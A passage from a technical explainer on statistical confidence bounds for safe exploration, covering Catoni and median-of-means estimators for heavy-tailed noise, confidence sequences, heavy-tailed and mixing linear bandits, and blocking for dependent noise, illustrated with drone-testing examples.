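$$\sum_{i=1}^n \psi\big(a(X_i-y)\big)=0, \qquad \psi(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(1+x+x^2/2), & x\ge 0,\\ -\ln(1-x+x^2/2), & x<0.\end{cases}$$

The scale $a$ is roughly $\sqrt{2L/n}/\sigma$, with $L = \ln(2/\delta)$ as before. For 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.001$, a reading $5\sigma$ from $y$ counts as if it were $4.8\sigma$ away, so ordinary readings keep nearly their full influence. A reading $316\sigma$ away counts as if it were roughly $55\sigma$ away.

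The proof rests on the inequality $e^{\psi(x)} \le 1 + x + x^2/2$, which holds for every $x$. Taking expectations on the right requires only a mean and a variance, so the transformed readings have a finite exponential moment even when the originals do not. From there the argument through Markov's inequality works as it does for sub-Gaussian noise. In the form that Lugosi and Mendelson give, the error is less than

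$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-2\ln(2/\delta)}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $n > 2\ln(2/\delta)$. The constant $\sqrt2$ is the best possible. If the analyst has only an upper bound on $\sigma$, the theorem holds with that bound in its place.

| Method, for 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.001$ | Half-width | What the estimate needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $1.21\sigma$ | $\delta$ |
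| Ordinary mean, Chebyshev | $1.00\sigma$ | nothing |
| Median-of-means, 56 groups | $0.47\sigma$ | $\delta$ |
| Median-of-means, 33 groups, exact binomial | $0.37\sigma$ | $\delta$ |
| Truncation around a correct guess | $0.19\sigma$ | $\delta$, $\sigma$, a guess at the mean |
| Catoni | $0.124\sigma$ | $\delta$, $\sigma$ |
| Ordinary mean, sub-Gaussian noise | $0.123\sigma$ | nothing |

With Catoni's estimator, replacing the sub-Gaussian assumption with a variance bound widens the interval by less than 1 percent. Because the interval's width depends on $\delta$ only through its logarithm, the interval also stays fairly narrow when choosing among many candidates. A union bound widens it by about the same factor as for sub-Gaussian noise once $n$ is well above the logarithm of the number of candidates.

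The analyst has to choose the failure probability $\delta$ before calculating the estimate. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that if the variance is finite but otherwise unknown, no single estimator reaches the sub-Gaussian rate at two very different values of $\delta$. Additional knowledge removes this obstacle. For example, if the third moment is finite, median-of-means with a number of groups proportional to $\sqrt n$ works for a wide range of $\delta$ at once.

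### When the variance may be infinite

Some noise is too heavy-tailed for a variance bound. The analyst may then have a moment bound $\mathbb{E}|\eta|^{1+\varepsilon} \le \nu^{1+\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon$ below 1, where $\nu$ is in the same units as the readings. Median-of-means still works, with $8\ln(2/\delta)$ groups. Lugosi and Mendelson give an error bound of

$$8\cdot 12^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}\;\nu\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}.$$

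A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For every estimator, there is a distribution with the same moment bound on which the error exceeds $\nu(\ln(2/\delta)/n)^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$ with probability at least $\delta$.

Because of the exponent, halving the width takes 4 times as many runs when $\varepsilon = 1$, 8 times as many when $\varepsilon = 1/2$, and about 2,000 times as many when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

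Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020) obtain much better constants in *A Generalized Catoni's M-Estimator under Finite α-th Moment Assumption*. They replace the term $x^2/2$ in Catoni's function with $|x|^{1+\varepsilon}/(1+\varepsilon)$, so the proof needs only a finite moment of order $1+\varepsilon$. The table gives the bounds at $\varepsilon = 1/2$.

| Method, for 1,000 runs, $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$ | Half-width |
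|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | $15.9\nu$ |
| Median-of-means | $3.5\nu$ |
| Generalized Catoni | $0.47\nu$ |
| Lower limit for any estimator | $0.20\nu$ |

Better analysis could not give the ordinary mean a tight bound here, because Chen and colleagues construct a distribution for which its error is at least $7.6\nu$ with probability 0.001.

A learner usually needs bounds on many means at once. A union bound is enough for a finite list of settings. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, treat infinite families of functions whose means must all be estimated from the same data, and they keep the logarithmic dependence on $\delta$. However, their theorem requires at least 7,000 groups, and with a variance bound each group must contain more than 100,000 runs to guarantee an error below $\sigma$. The theorem shows how the required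 sample size grows, but it does not give an interval usable in an experiment.

### Checking after every run

Catoni's estimator has to be tuned to a fixed $n$, and its interval holds only for that $n$. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* removes this restriction. Choose a scale $\lambda_i$ for each run before seeing its reading, and for a candidate value $m$ define

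$$M_t(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\exp\!\Big(\psi\big(\lambda_i(X_i-m)\big)-\tfrac12\lambda_i^2\sigma^2\Big).$$

At the true value, the inequality for $e^{\psi}$ shows that each factor has expectation at most 1 given the past. The product is thus a nonnegative supermartingale, and Ville's inequality applies. Using the same argument with the sign of $\psi$ reversed, one obtains a confidence sequence: after run $t$, keep every $m$ for which

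$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{t}\psi\big(\lambda_i(X_i-m)\big)\Big| \le \ln\frac{2}{\delta}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lambda_i^2.$$

The sum decreases as $m$ grows, so the endpoints are easy to compute numerically. If $\lambda_i$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{i}$, the interval narrows at the usual rate up to logarithmic factors.

The guarantee holds for dependent runs as long as each reading, given the past, has mean $\mu$ and variance at most $\sigma^2$. The noise scale may therefore depend on earlier results, but the guarantee does not hold if noise carries over from one run to the next.

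A safety check needs only the lower side, so a setting passes once $M_t(0)$ reaches $1/\delta$. Because $\psi$ is increasing, $M_t(0)$ remains a supermartingale even if the conditional mean varies from run to run, as long as it never rises above zero. Such a setting therefore has probability at most $\delta$ of ever passing.

In simulations with Student's $t$ noise with three degrees of freedom, the confidence sequence kept its total error rate below 5 percent over 800 runs, while Catoni's fixed-$n$ interval, checked after every run, soon exceeded that rate. In another example, the sequence's lower bound rose above zero after 246 runs, compared with 880 for a union bound over Catoni's fixed-$n$ intervals. With normal data, the sequence was about as wide as those designed for sub-Gaussian noise.

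For infinite variance, the same paper follows Chen and colleagues in replacing $x^2/2$ with $|x|^{1+\varepsilon}/(1+\varepsilon)$, and the interval then shrinks like $t^{-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$ up to a logarithm. Bhatt, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance*, find that a coefficient smaller than $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ is enough. At $\varepsilon = 1/2$ it falls from 0.67 to 0.44, which cuts by a third the part of the width that comes from the moment bound. They also prove a lower bound for sequences of this type, which shows that the published widths are close to the best possible, with some room for improvement.

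### Regression when the learner chooses the inputs

A learner can use least-squares regression to estimate results at settings it has not tried, but this regression is as sensitive to extreme readings as the mean is. Median-of-means and truncation are both harder to apply to regression than to a simple mean. In earlier algorithms, median-of-means required the learner to repeat the same setting many times. Truncation required a bound on the moments of the readings, not just of the noise, so the interval stays wide even when there is hardly any noise.

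Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits*, use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones:

$$f_\tau(z)=\begin{cases} z^2/2, & |z|\le\tau,\\ \tau|z|-\tau^2/2, & |z|>\tau.\end{cases}$$

A linear bandit is a learner that repeatedly chooses an input $x_t$ and observes $x_t^\top\theta^*$ plus noise. Previous Huber methods solved the whole regression again in every round, using all past data. The new algorithm looks at each reading only once. It divides the residual of the current estimate by a noise scale $\sigma_t$, caps the result at $\pm\tau_t$, and updates the estimate:

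$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=\hat\theta_t+V_t^{-1}x_t\,\frac{\operatorname{cap}_{\tau_t}(z_t)}{\sigma_t}, \qquad z_t=\frac{y_t-x_t^\top\hat\theta_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

If the norm of $\tilde\theta_{t+1}$ exceeds the known bound on $\|\theta^*\|$, the algorithm projects it back into the ball of that radius. As in least squares, the matrix $V_t$ records how thoroughly the learner has explored each direction. The cap is tighter for unfamiliar inputs, where a single bad reading could do the most damage. The computation per round no longer grows with the number of past runs.

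With a moment bound $\nu$ that holds in every round, the regret over $T$ rounds is of order $d\,T^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$, up to logarithmic factors. This power of $T$ is expected, since mean-estimation errors of order $t^{-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$ add up to order $T^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$. Wang and colleagues call the bound optimal, including the factor $d$, based on an earlier lower bound. If the learner knows a separate bound $\nu_t$ for each round, the regret is smaller when most rounds have little noise.

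A good regret rate doesn't guarantee a usable safety bound, because the rate omits constants. The confidence radius in the Huber theorem contains a factor of 107. For two-dimensional inputs, a $\theta^*$ of length at most 1, a variance bound of 1 and 18,000 rounds (the size of Wang and colleagues' experiment), the radius is about 4,700. This assumes a total failure probability of 0.001 and the regularization from their regret theorem. The half-width for an input of length 1 is at least 70 even after the last round, although every true value lies between −1 and 1. Under sub-Gaussian noise with the same scale, the ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues would give a half-width of about 0.05 for an input used in every round. In this example, a learner that used the Huber theorem as a safety rule would never leave its initial safe set. It could reduce the radius by trial and error, but the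 theorem's guarantee would no longer apply.

Much sharper bounds exist for noise with tails between sub-Gaussian and heavy. Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas (2026), in *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity*, assume the Bernstein condition: for some constants $B$ and $\sigma$, the conditional $k$-th absolute moment of the noise is at most $\tfrac12\,k!\,B^{k-2}\sigma^2$ for every $k \ge 2$. This allows exponential tails, which are heavier than Gaussian ones. Their inequality bounds the same normalized noise sum as that of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, but its leading term depends on the noise's standard deviation rather than its range. This makes the bound much tighter when the noise has a wide range but rarely takes extreme values. If the noise is bounded and has constant variance, the learner can estimate the variance from the data with only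 a slightly looser bound. The theorem requires every moment to be finite, so it does not apply when the analyst knows only a variance bound.

### Why the analyst must know some limit on the tails

All of these intervals depend on a number, $\sigma$ or $\nu$, that can't be obtained from the data. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that this is unavoidable. As *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* explains, without a known moment bound, no test of whether a mean is zero can detect a nonzero mean more often than it raises a false alarm. It is therefore impossible to construct intervals that shrink to zero width.

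Suppose a method produces a lower confidence bound that is valid with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every distribution with a finite mean. Take any such distribution $P$ and mix in one extremely low value with a tiny probability $p$. However small $p$ is, a low enough value gives the mixture any chosen mean $m$ below that of $P$. Under the mixture, the bound must be at most $m$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. But all $n$ runs from the mixture come from $P$ with probability $(1-p)^n$, which tends to 1 as $p$ shrinks. The bound must therefore also be at most $m$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the data come from $P$. Since this holds for every such $m$, the bound is minus infinity with probability at least $1-\delta$, and a safety check based on it would almost never pass any system.

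Assuming only that the variance is finite does not help, because every mixture in this argument has finite variance if $P$ does. The analyst needs a numerical bound on the variance, and has to get it from a source other than the readings.

If that number is a guess, it matters greatly in which direction it is wrong. Suppose the analyst tunes Catoni's estimator to a standard deviation $s$ when the true one is $\sigma$. For large $n$, the proof still guarantees an error of at most

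$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\left(\frac{s}{2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2s}\right),$$

whereas the analyst reports $s\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/n}$. A guess that is too large by a factor of two or too small by a factor of two makes the guaranteed error 25 percent larger than with perfect tuning. The estimate itself hardly suffers. But in the first case the reported margin is wider than necessary, and in the second it is only 40 percent of what the theorem supports. Overestimating $\sigma$ by a factor of two costs four times as many runs for the same reported margin, and underestimating it forfeits the guarantee.

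An analyst who doubts that the variance is finite can also assume less about the tails by switching to $\varepsilon = 1/2$. They can keep the same number $\sigma$, because a bound on the standard deviation is a valid $\nu$ for any smaller $\varepsilon$. For 1,000 runs at $\delta = 0.001$, this switch widens the interval from $0.12\sigma$ to $0.47\sigma$.

A defensible bound on $\sigma$ often comes from separate limits on how bad an event can be and how often it happens. Suppose a crash can physically lower the drone's score by at most about 100, and the records of 6,900 comparable flights contain no crash. With 99.9 percent confidence, crashes then occur in at most one flight in a thousand, so they contribute at most about 10 to the variance, and $\sigma$ is at most 3.2 if other noise is negligible. The 0.1 percent chance that the limit on the crash rate is wrong counts towards the overall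 failure probability. With this bound on $\sigma$, Catoni's estimator needs about 55,000 flights for a one-sided margin of 0.05 at $\delta = 0.001$. An engineer who uses only the range of the scores needs about 14 million flights.

Without such an argument, the analyst can at least report how large $\sigma$ could be before the decision changes. If a thousand flights all score 0.05, the lower bound at $\delta = 0.001$ stays above zero for any assumed $\sigma$ up to 0.42. A crash rate of one in a thousand flights would mean a $\sigma$ of 3.2, so an engineer who can't rule out that rate has no grounds for calling the setting safe.

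## Which bounds hold when dependence between measurements fades with time?

If the effect of a disturbance fades with time, runs that are far enough apart are almost independent, and the standard bounds nearly hold for them. Blocking uses this fact to give a guarantee, but the resulting interval is wider, and the analyst must know how quickly the dependence fades.

### Blocking

In a simple test case, the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability in the first run, and each later run repeats the previous sign with probability $(1+\rho)/2$. Noise values $k$ runs apart then have correlation $\rho^k$, as with autoregressive noise.

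Blocking, which Abélès and colleagues credit to a 1994 paper by Bin Yu, first splits the $n$ runs into $d$ groups. The first group contains runs $1$, $1+d$, $1+2d$ and so on, and the second contains runs $2$, $2+d$, $2+2d$ and so on. Each group has $m = n/d$ runs that are at least $d$ apart.

Next, the analyst treats the runs within a group as independent and accounts for the error this causes. The β-mixing coefficient $\beta(d)$ measures that error. It is the most that the probability of any event could change if the runs up to some run $j$ were independent of the runs from $j+d$ onwards. Mirzaei, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications*, explain that treating the $m$ runs in a group as independent changes a probability by at most $(m-1)\beta(d)$. For the two-valued noise, $\beta(d) = \rho^d/2$.

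Finally, the analyst applies the ordinary sub-Gaussian bound to each group and a union bound over the groups. The overall average can be wrong by $w$ only if at least one group average is, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{error} \ge w) \le 2d\,e^{-mw^2/(2\sigma^2)} + d(m-1)\beta(d).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $w$, so $d$ must be large enough to bring it below $\delta$. The first term then determines the width, as if there were only $n/d$ runs.

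For a million runs with $\rho = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.001$ and $d = 200$, blocking gives a half-width of 0.073, compared with 0.0039 for independent noise. Multiplying the independent-noise half-width by the square root of the variance inflation would give only 0.017, but that correction relies on normal noise with a known correlation. The blocking interval is so much wider because it allows for all 200 groups erring in the same direction.

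Mirzaei and colleagues reduce this loss by dividing the runs into consecutive blocks of length $\ell$ and assigning alternate blocks to two series. The block sums within each series are nearly independent, and a Bernstein inequality bounds their deviation using the variance $V$ of a block's average. The leading term of the bound is of order $\sqrt{\ell V/n}$. When correlations fade quickly, $V$ is roughly the variance inflation times $\sigma^2/\ell$, so $\ell$ cancels from the leading term and affects only a second term of order $\ell/n$. In the example, blocks of 160 runs give a half-width of about 0.033. Estimating $V$ from the data raises the constant in the second term from 8/3 to 22 and the half-width to 0.060. The theorem requires bounded readings and still assumes $\beta(\ell)$ is known.

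### Which noise fits the assumption of Abélès and colleagues?

A learner's settings depend on earlier readings, which the argument for averages doesn't allow. Abélès and colleagues adapt blocking to a linear bandit. They assume mixing sub-Gaussian noise, which means that the part of the noise predictable $d$ runs ahead is at most $\phi_d$ in size.

This limit must hold for every possible past, which makes it similar to φ-mixing. The φ-mixing coefficient $\varphi(d)$ is the most that knowing a past event happened can change the probability of an event at least $d$ runs later. If the noise has mean zero and stays between $-b$ and $b$, its conditional mean is at most $2b\,\varphi(d)$ in absolute value, so bounded φ-mixing noise satisfies the assumption. For the two-valued noise, $\varphi(d) = \rho^d/2$ and $\phi_d = \rho^d$.

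Normal autoregressive noise fails the assumption. Its conditional mean is $\rho^d\eta_{t-d}$, which can be arbitrarily large because $\eta_{t-d}$ is normal, so no finite $\phi_d$ bounds it for every past. The noise isn't φ-mixing either. After a sufficiently extreme past value, the noise $d$ runs later is almost certain to fall in a range where it would otherwise almost never fall, so $\varphi(d) = 1$ for every $d$. The β-mixing coefficient averages over pasts instead of taking the worst one, and it falls to roughly $\rho^d/\pi$ for large $d$.

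With a small change, the proof also covers this noise for a fixed number of runs $T$. If the noise has standard deviation 1, all $T$ values stay below $\sqrt{2\ln(2T/\delta')}$ in absolute value with probability at least $1-\delta'$. One can therefore stop the argument at the first value that exceeds this bound, add $\delta'$ to the failure probability, and use $\phi_d = \rho^d\sqrt{2\ln(2T/\delta')}$. For $T = 10{,}000$ and $\delta' = 0.0005$, the square root is 5.9. To offset this factor, $d$ must increase by about 3 runs at $\rho = 0.5$ and 17 at $\rho = 0.9$.

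### The confidence set and the game behind it

Let each setting be a vector of $p$ numbers with length at most 1, and let the unknown $\theta^*$ have length at most $B$. As before, $V_t = \lambda I + \sum_s x_sx_s^\top$, but $\hat\theta_t$ is now the least-squares estimate among vectors of length at most $B$. With $\sigma = 1$, the confidence set of Abélès and colleagues contains every $\theta$ of length at most $B$ for which $\tfrac12\|\theta-\hat\theta_t\|_{V_t}^2$ is at most

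$$R_t = \frac{dp}{2}\ln\frac{(B+1)^2e\,\max(dp,\,t+d)}{dp} + d\ln\frac{d}{\delta} + (2B+1)\,t\,\phi_d + 2\lambda B^2.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the set contains $\theta^*$ for all $t$ at once. (The published proposition has $B+1$ in the third term, but the proof in the appendix arrives at $2B+1$, and a safety check should use the larger value.)

The proof uses an imaginary forecaster who, before each run $s$, sees the setting $x_s$ and announces a probability distribution over $\theta$. The forecaster's loss is large if this distribution made the actual reading improbable. Under standard noise, the loss of $\theta^*$ is very unlikely to exceed the forecaster's by much, because the forecaster can't predict the noise. The excess is the logarithm of a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality bounds it. The forecaster's loss can't be much larger than that of the best fit in hindsight,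 $\hat\theta_t$. So $\theta^*$ fits the data almost as well as $\hat\theta_t$ does, and the two must be close.

With dependent noise, a forecaster that saw the latest readings could predict part of the next error. Abélès and colleagues therefore delay the readings by $d$ rounds. They use $d$ forecasters in parallel, each of which predicts every $d$-th round and learns only from the readings in those rounds.

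Each term of $R_t$ has its origin in this game:

- The first term is the most that the $d$ forecasters together can lose to the best fit in hindsight. Each one has to learn $p$ parameters from scratch.
- The second comes from applying Ville's inequality to each group with failure probability $\delta/d$.
- The third covers the noise that remains predictable after $d$ runs. The forecasters consider vectors of length up to $B+1$, so their predictions differ from the truth by at most $2B+1$, and each run adds at most that difference times $\phi_d$.
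- The last is the cost of adding $\lambda I$ to $V_t$.

### Choosing the delay

A longer delay makes the first two terms grow roughly in proportion to $d$, while the third shrinks. For $\phi_d = Ce^{-d/\tau}$, Abélès and colleagues choose

$$d = \left\lceil \tau\ln\frac{BCT}{p}\right\rceil.$$

This makes $\phi_d$ at most $p/(BT)$, so the third term totals at most $(2B+1)p/B$ over $T$ runs, however large $T$ is. One can also choose $d$ to minimize $R_T$ directly. If each extra round of delay increases the sum of the first two terms by about $A$, the total is about $Ad + (2B+1)TCe^{-d/\tau}$, which is smallest at $d = \tau\ln\big((2B+1)CT/(A\tau)\big)$.

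For two-valued noise with $\rho = 0.5$, $C$ is 1 and $\tau$ is $1/\ln 2$, or 1.44. With $T = 10{,}000$, $p = 2$, $B = \lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the published rule gives $d = 13$ and, for an input of length 1 used in every run, a half-width of 0.22. Direct minimization gives $d = 10$ and a half-width of 0.20. The published rule widens the interval by only about 6 percent.

For a fixed $d$, the confidence set remains valid forever but stops shrinking, because the third term grows as fast as the data accumulate. For an input used in every run, the half-width levels off at $\sqrt{2(2B+1)\phi_d}$. With $d = 5$ in this example, it never falls below 0.43. If all runs share an offset, no delay helps, because $\phi_d$ does not fall as $d$ grows.

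The delay $d$ widens the radius of the confidence set by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The learner also chooses using data that are $d$ rounds old, which contributes another factor of about $\sqrt d$. The worst-case regret is therefore larger than under independent noise by a factor of about $d$, or $\tau\ln T$. If dependence fades only like $d^{-r}$, the best delay grows like $T^{1/(1+r)}$ and the regret bound like $T^{(3+r)/(2(1+r))}$. At $r = 3$ this bound is $T^{0.75}$, and for $r \le 1$ it is no better than the trivial one.

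### Why decisions must wait too

Mixing-LinUCB, the algorithm of Abélès and colleagues, chooses the setting $x_t$ for run $t$ from the confidence set of run $t-d$. The confidence set itself depends on this delay, because the proof requires the noise up to run $t-d$ to determine $x_t$. Otherwise $x_t$ can contain information about more recent noise, and the bound $\phi_d$ no longer limits the error in run $t$.

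When noise is correlated, switching between settings in response to readings can bias the data enough for an unsafe setting to pass the check. Suppose an engineer tests a candidate setting $x = 1$, whose true value is −0.3, and has a standby setting $x = 0$. The noise is two-valued with $\rho = 0.5$. As a precaution, the engineer uses the candidate only after a positive reading and returns to the standby after a negative one. Because the noise tends to keep its sign, it averages +0.5 when the candidate is used, and the estimate settles near +0.2. With $d = 10$, $B = \lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the confidence set excludes the true value after about 1,600 runs, and the unsafe candidate passes the check after about 15,000. The engineer could safely have ended the whole campaign after a bad reading, because the guarantee covers all $t$ at once.

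### From regret to a safety check

Abélès and colleagues prove a bound on regret and don't consider safety limits. Their confidence set can nevertheless serve as a safety check if the readings measure the constraint value. A setting $x$ may be used in run $t$ if

$$x^\top\hat\theta_{t-d} - \sqrt{2R_{t-d}}\,\sqrt{x^\top V_{t-d}^{-1}x} \ge 0.$$

For the first $d$ runs, the learner must choose settings from the initial safe set in an order fixed beforehand. After that, at run $t$, it may choose any setting that passes, as long as it uses no reading newer than run $t-d$. Under these rules, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner never uses a setting whose true value is negative.

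The regret theorem doesn't carry over as easily, because it assumes that the available settings are fixed in advance, whereas a safe set depends on the data. Abélès and colleagues note that their analysis would still work if the available settings depended only on delayed information. Even then, the regret would compare the learner with the best setting in the current safe set, and the theorem would not show that this set ever grows. If the engineer measures performance and the constraint separately, the noise in the constraint measurements must also satisfy the assumption given the past noise in both, because both affect which setting the learner chooses.

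### Using one reading per block

In *Restless Linear Bandits*, Khaleghi (2024) studies a linear bandit whose parameter $\theta_t$ fluctuates around a fixed mean $\theta^*$. Khaleghi assumes that the φ-mixing coefficients of $\theta_t$ at lag $m$ are at most $ae^{-\gamma m}$. The algorithm, LinMix-UCB, divides time into blocks of length $k$ and uses only the first reading of each block in its regression. It starts using the resulting confidence set in the next block.

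The proof uses a coupling lemma by Berbee, which gives a sequence of independent parameters that agrees with the actual ones at the start of every block, except with probability at most $\beta(k)$ per block. As long as the two sequences agree, the learner behaves exactly as it would with independent noise, so the ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applies. The same argument works for noise added to the readings. Since it needs only $\beta(k)$ to be small, it also covers normal autoregressive noise.

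Discarding nearly all the readings hardly widens the bound, as the table shows. The table's half-widths are for the earlier example with 10,000 runs, and the last row assigns half of $\delta$ to the coupling.

| Bound | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (valid only for independent noise) | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Abélès and colleagues, $d = 13$ and $81$ | 0.22 | 0.54 |
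| One reading per block, $k = 20$ and $109$ | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Using one reading per block also gives a safe learner more freedom. Readings from the other runs don't enter the regression, so the learner can switch to a standby setting in those runs after a bad reading without biasing the estimate. It must choose settings without reacting to recent noise only for the runs used in the regression.

Khaleghi's regret result is less certain. The preprint bounds the regret of each round by a constant and then states a total that grows like $\sqrt n$, which doesn't follow. The usual argument for linear bandits would probably give a total of order $\sqrt n$, but with a factor of $p$ instead of the stated $\sqrt p$. The benchmark is also weak, because it always plays the best action for the mean parameter. A policy that uses the dependence to predict $\theta_t$ could collect more reward, by an amount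 that may grow in proportion to $n$.

Dependence can loosen a regret bound less when it affects only the inputs. In *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026), the environment supplies inputs that follow a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. The dependence adds only a lower-order term to the expected regret instead of multiplying it. In a bound that holds with high probability, the kind that safety requires, the additional term again grows like $\sqrt T$ and depends on the mixing rate.

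### Can the data reveal the mixing rate?

All the finite-sample guarantees above assume that the rate at which dependence fades is known. Doubling the assumed $\tau$ roughly doubles $d$ and widens the interval by a factor of about 1.4. If the assumed $\tau$ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. According to Mirzaei and colleagues, analysts who have seen only one sequence from an unknown process choose the mixing coefficients largely by what seems plausible.

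The strongest result on estimating the rate at which dependence fades applies to Markov chains with finitely many states. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gives a confidence interval for the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which every probability is within 1/4 of its long-run value, whatever the starting state. The interval is valid at any sample size and requires no prior knowledge of the chain's parameters. The chain must be reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves from state $i$ to state $j$ as often as from $j$ to $i$.

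The error bound for a direct estimate of the mixing time depends on the mixing rate itself, which is unknown, and on the frequency of the rarest state. Hsu and colleagues therefore estimate the transition probabilities first. The accuracy of those estimates depends on how often the chain has visited each state, which the analyst can count. If the resulting upper limit on the mixing time is $u$, noise that is a function of the state and never exceeds $b$ in size satisfies the assumption of Abélès and colleagues with $\phi_d = 2b\cdot 2^{-\lfloor d/u\rfloor}$. The chance that this limit is wrong must count towards $\delta$.

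The interval can require a very long record. Let $\pi_\star$ be the long-run frequency of the rarest state and $\gamma_\star$ the spectral gap, which is roughly the inverse of the mixing time. Hsu and colleagues show that if the rarest state may occur as seldom as once in a thousand steps, then for any estimator based on 250 steps, some two-state chain makes its estimate of $\gamma_\star$ wrong by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8. A record that short may not include the rare state, in which case it doesn't show how long the state lasts. In some chains with many states, an accurate estimate requires visiting each state about $1/\gamma_\star$ times, up to a logarithm. Their estimator needs on the order of $1/(\pi_\star\gamma_\star^3)$ steps to be accurate within a constant factor. An extended version, *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017),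 reduces this to $1/(\pi_\star\gamma_\star)$, again up to logarithms, which is a hundredfold reduction at $\gamma_\star = 0.1$.

Without the Markov assumption, the known results hold only in the limit of infinite data. Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021), in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, estimate the sum of the β-mixing coefficients from one sequence. They assume only that the process is stationary (its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time) and ergodic (long-run averages converge to their expected values). If the sum is finite, they can also test whether the coefficients stay below a proposed rate. The estimates converge to the true values, but the theorems don't bound the error after any given number of runs. No such bound could hold for every stationary process, because a disturbance that changes once in a million runs looks like a constant offset in a record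 of a thousand.

Khaleghi and Lugosi left the φ-mixing case open because $\varphi(d)$ may depend on past events so rare that they hardly appear in the data. Yao (2026), in *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients*, offers a solution that ignores events below a frequency threshold and lowers the threshold as data accumulate. If the proof is correct, the sum of the coefficients can be estimated consistently, but this result too is purely asymptotic.

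In *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory*, Ge and Liu (2026) build confidence sequences without using mixing coefficients. They instead estimate the long-run variance, which is the ordinary variance times its inflation from dependence. Dependence must fade at a polynomial rate, but the analyst doesn't need to know the rate. The method covers normal autoregressive noise. However, its error probability is correct only after a long enough initial period, and the theory doesn't specify how long. A safe learner relies on its bounds from the first runs, before this guarantee applies.

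Estimation is harder still for a learner that is already choosing settings. Khaleghi notes that the existing estimators need a fully observed sequence, but a bandit learner observes only the part of the process that its actions reveal. An engineer can avoid this problem by measuring one known safe setting repeatedly before exploration starts and estimating the rate from those readings, provided the noise behaves the same way at the other settings.

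## What holds when the noise is both heavy-tailed and dependent?

A tracking camera can lose the drone and keep reporting the same wildly wrong position for several readings. Such noise is heavy-tailed and carries over from one run to the next. The estimators for heavy tails need noise with mean zero given the past, and most of the blocking bounds need bounded or sub-Gaussian noise, so neither method is enough alone. Median-of-means is easy to combine with blocking because it needs a concentration inequality only to bound the number of group averages that are far from the true mean.

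### Median-of-means with gaps

Suppose that in each run the camera repeats its previous error with probability $\rho = 0.9$ and otherwise makes a new one, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Errors $j$ runs apart have correlation $\rho^j$, so the variance inflation is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho) = 19$. Each new error is independent of all earlier ones, so the mixing coefficient $\beta(d)$ is at most $\rho^d$.

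The analyst forms $k$ groups of $m$ consecutive runs, skips $d$ runs between neighbouring groups, and takes the median of the group averages. A group average has variance $v\sigma^2/m$, where $v$ is the variance inflation. This formula involves only covariances, so it holds for any noise with finite variance. The argument for independent data then works with $\sigma\sqrt{v}$ in place of $\sigma$, apart from the mixing term that blocking adds:

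$$\mathbb{P}\left(|\text{median}-\mu| > 2\sigma\sqrt{v/m}\right) \le e^{-k/8} + (k-1)\beta(d).$$

If we ignore the gaps and the mixing term, $k = 8\ln(1/\delta)$ groups are enough, which gives a half-width of $\sigma\sqrt{32\,v\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. For 10,000 measurements, $\delta = 0.001$ and $v = 19$, the half-width is $0.65\sigma$, compared with $0.15\sigma$ for independent data.

The gaps reduce precision more than this estimate suggests. Using 58 groups of 58 runs, separated by gaps of 116 runs, keeps the total failure probability below 0.001, but two-thirds of the measurements then fall into gaps and the half-width is $1.05\sigma$. Replacing $e^{-k/8}$ with the exact binomial probability reduces the number of groups to 33, and with 178 runs per group and gaps of 128 runs, the half-width is $0.64\sigma$. The required gap grows only logarithmically with $k/\delta$, so for a million runs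 the gaps would take up less than 1 percent of the data.

Catoni's estimator combines the group averages better than the median does. Once the gaps have made the averages nearly independent, the analyst can treat each one as a single reading with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{v/m}$ and apply the estimator to them. With 42 groups of 128 runs and gaps of 112, this gives a half-width of $0.29\sigma$.

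| Method, for 10,000 runs, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.001$ | Half-width | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean, Chebyshev | $1.38\sigma$ | $\sigma$, $v$ |
| Median-of-means with gaps, Hoeffding | $1.05\sigma$ | $\sigma$, $v$, $\beta(d)$ |
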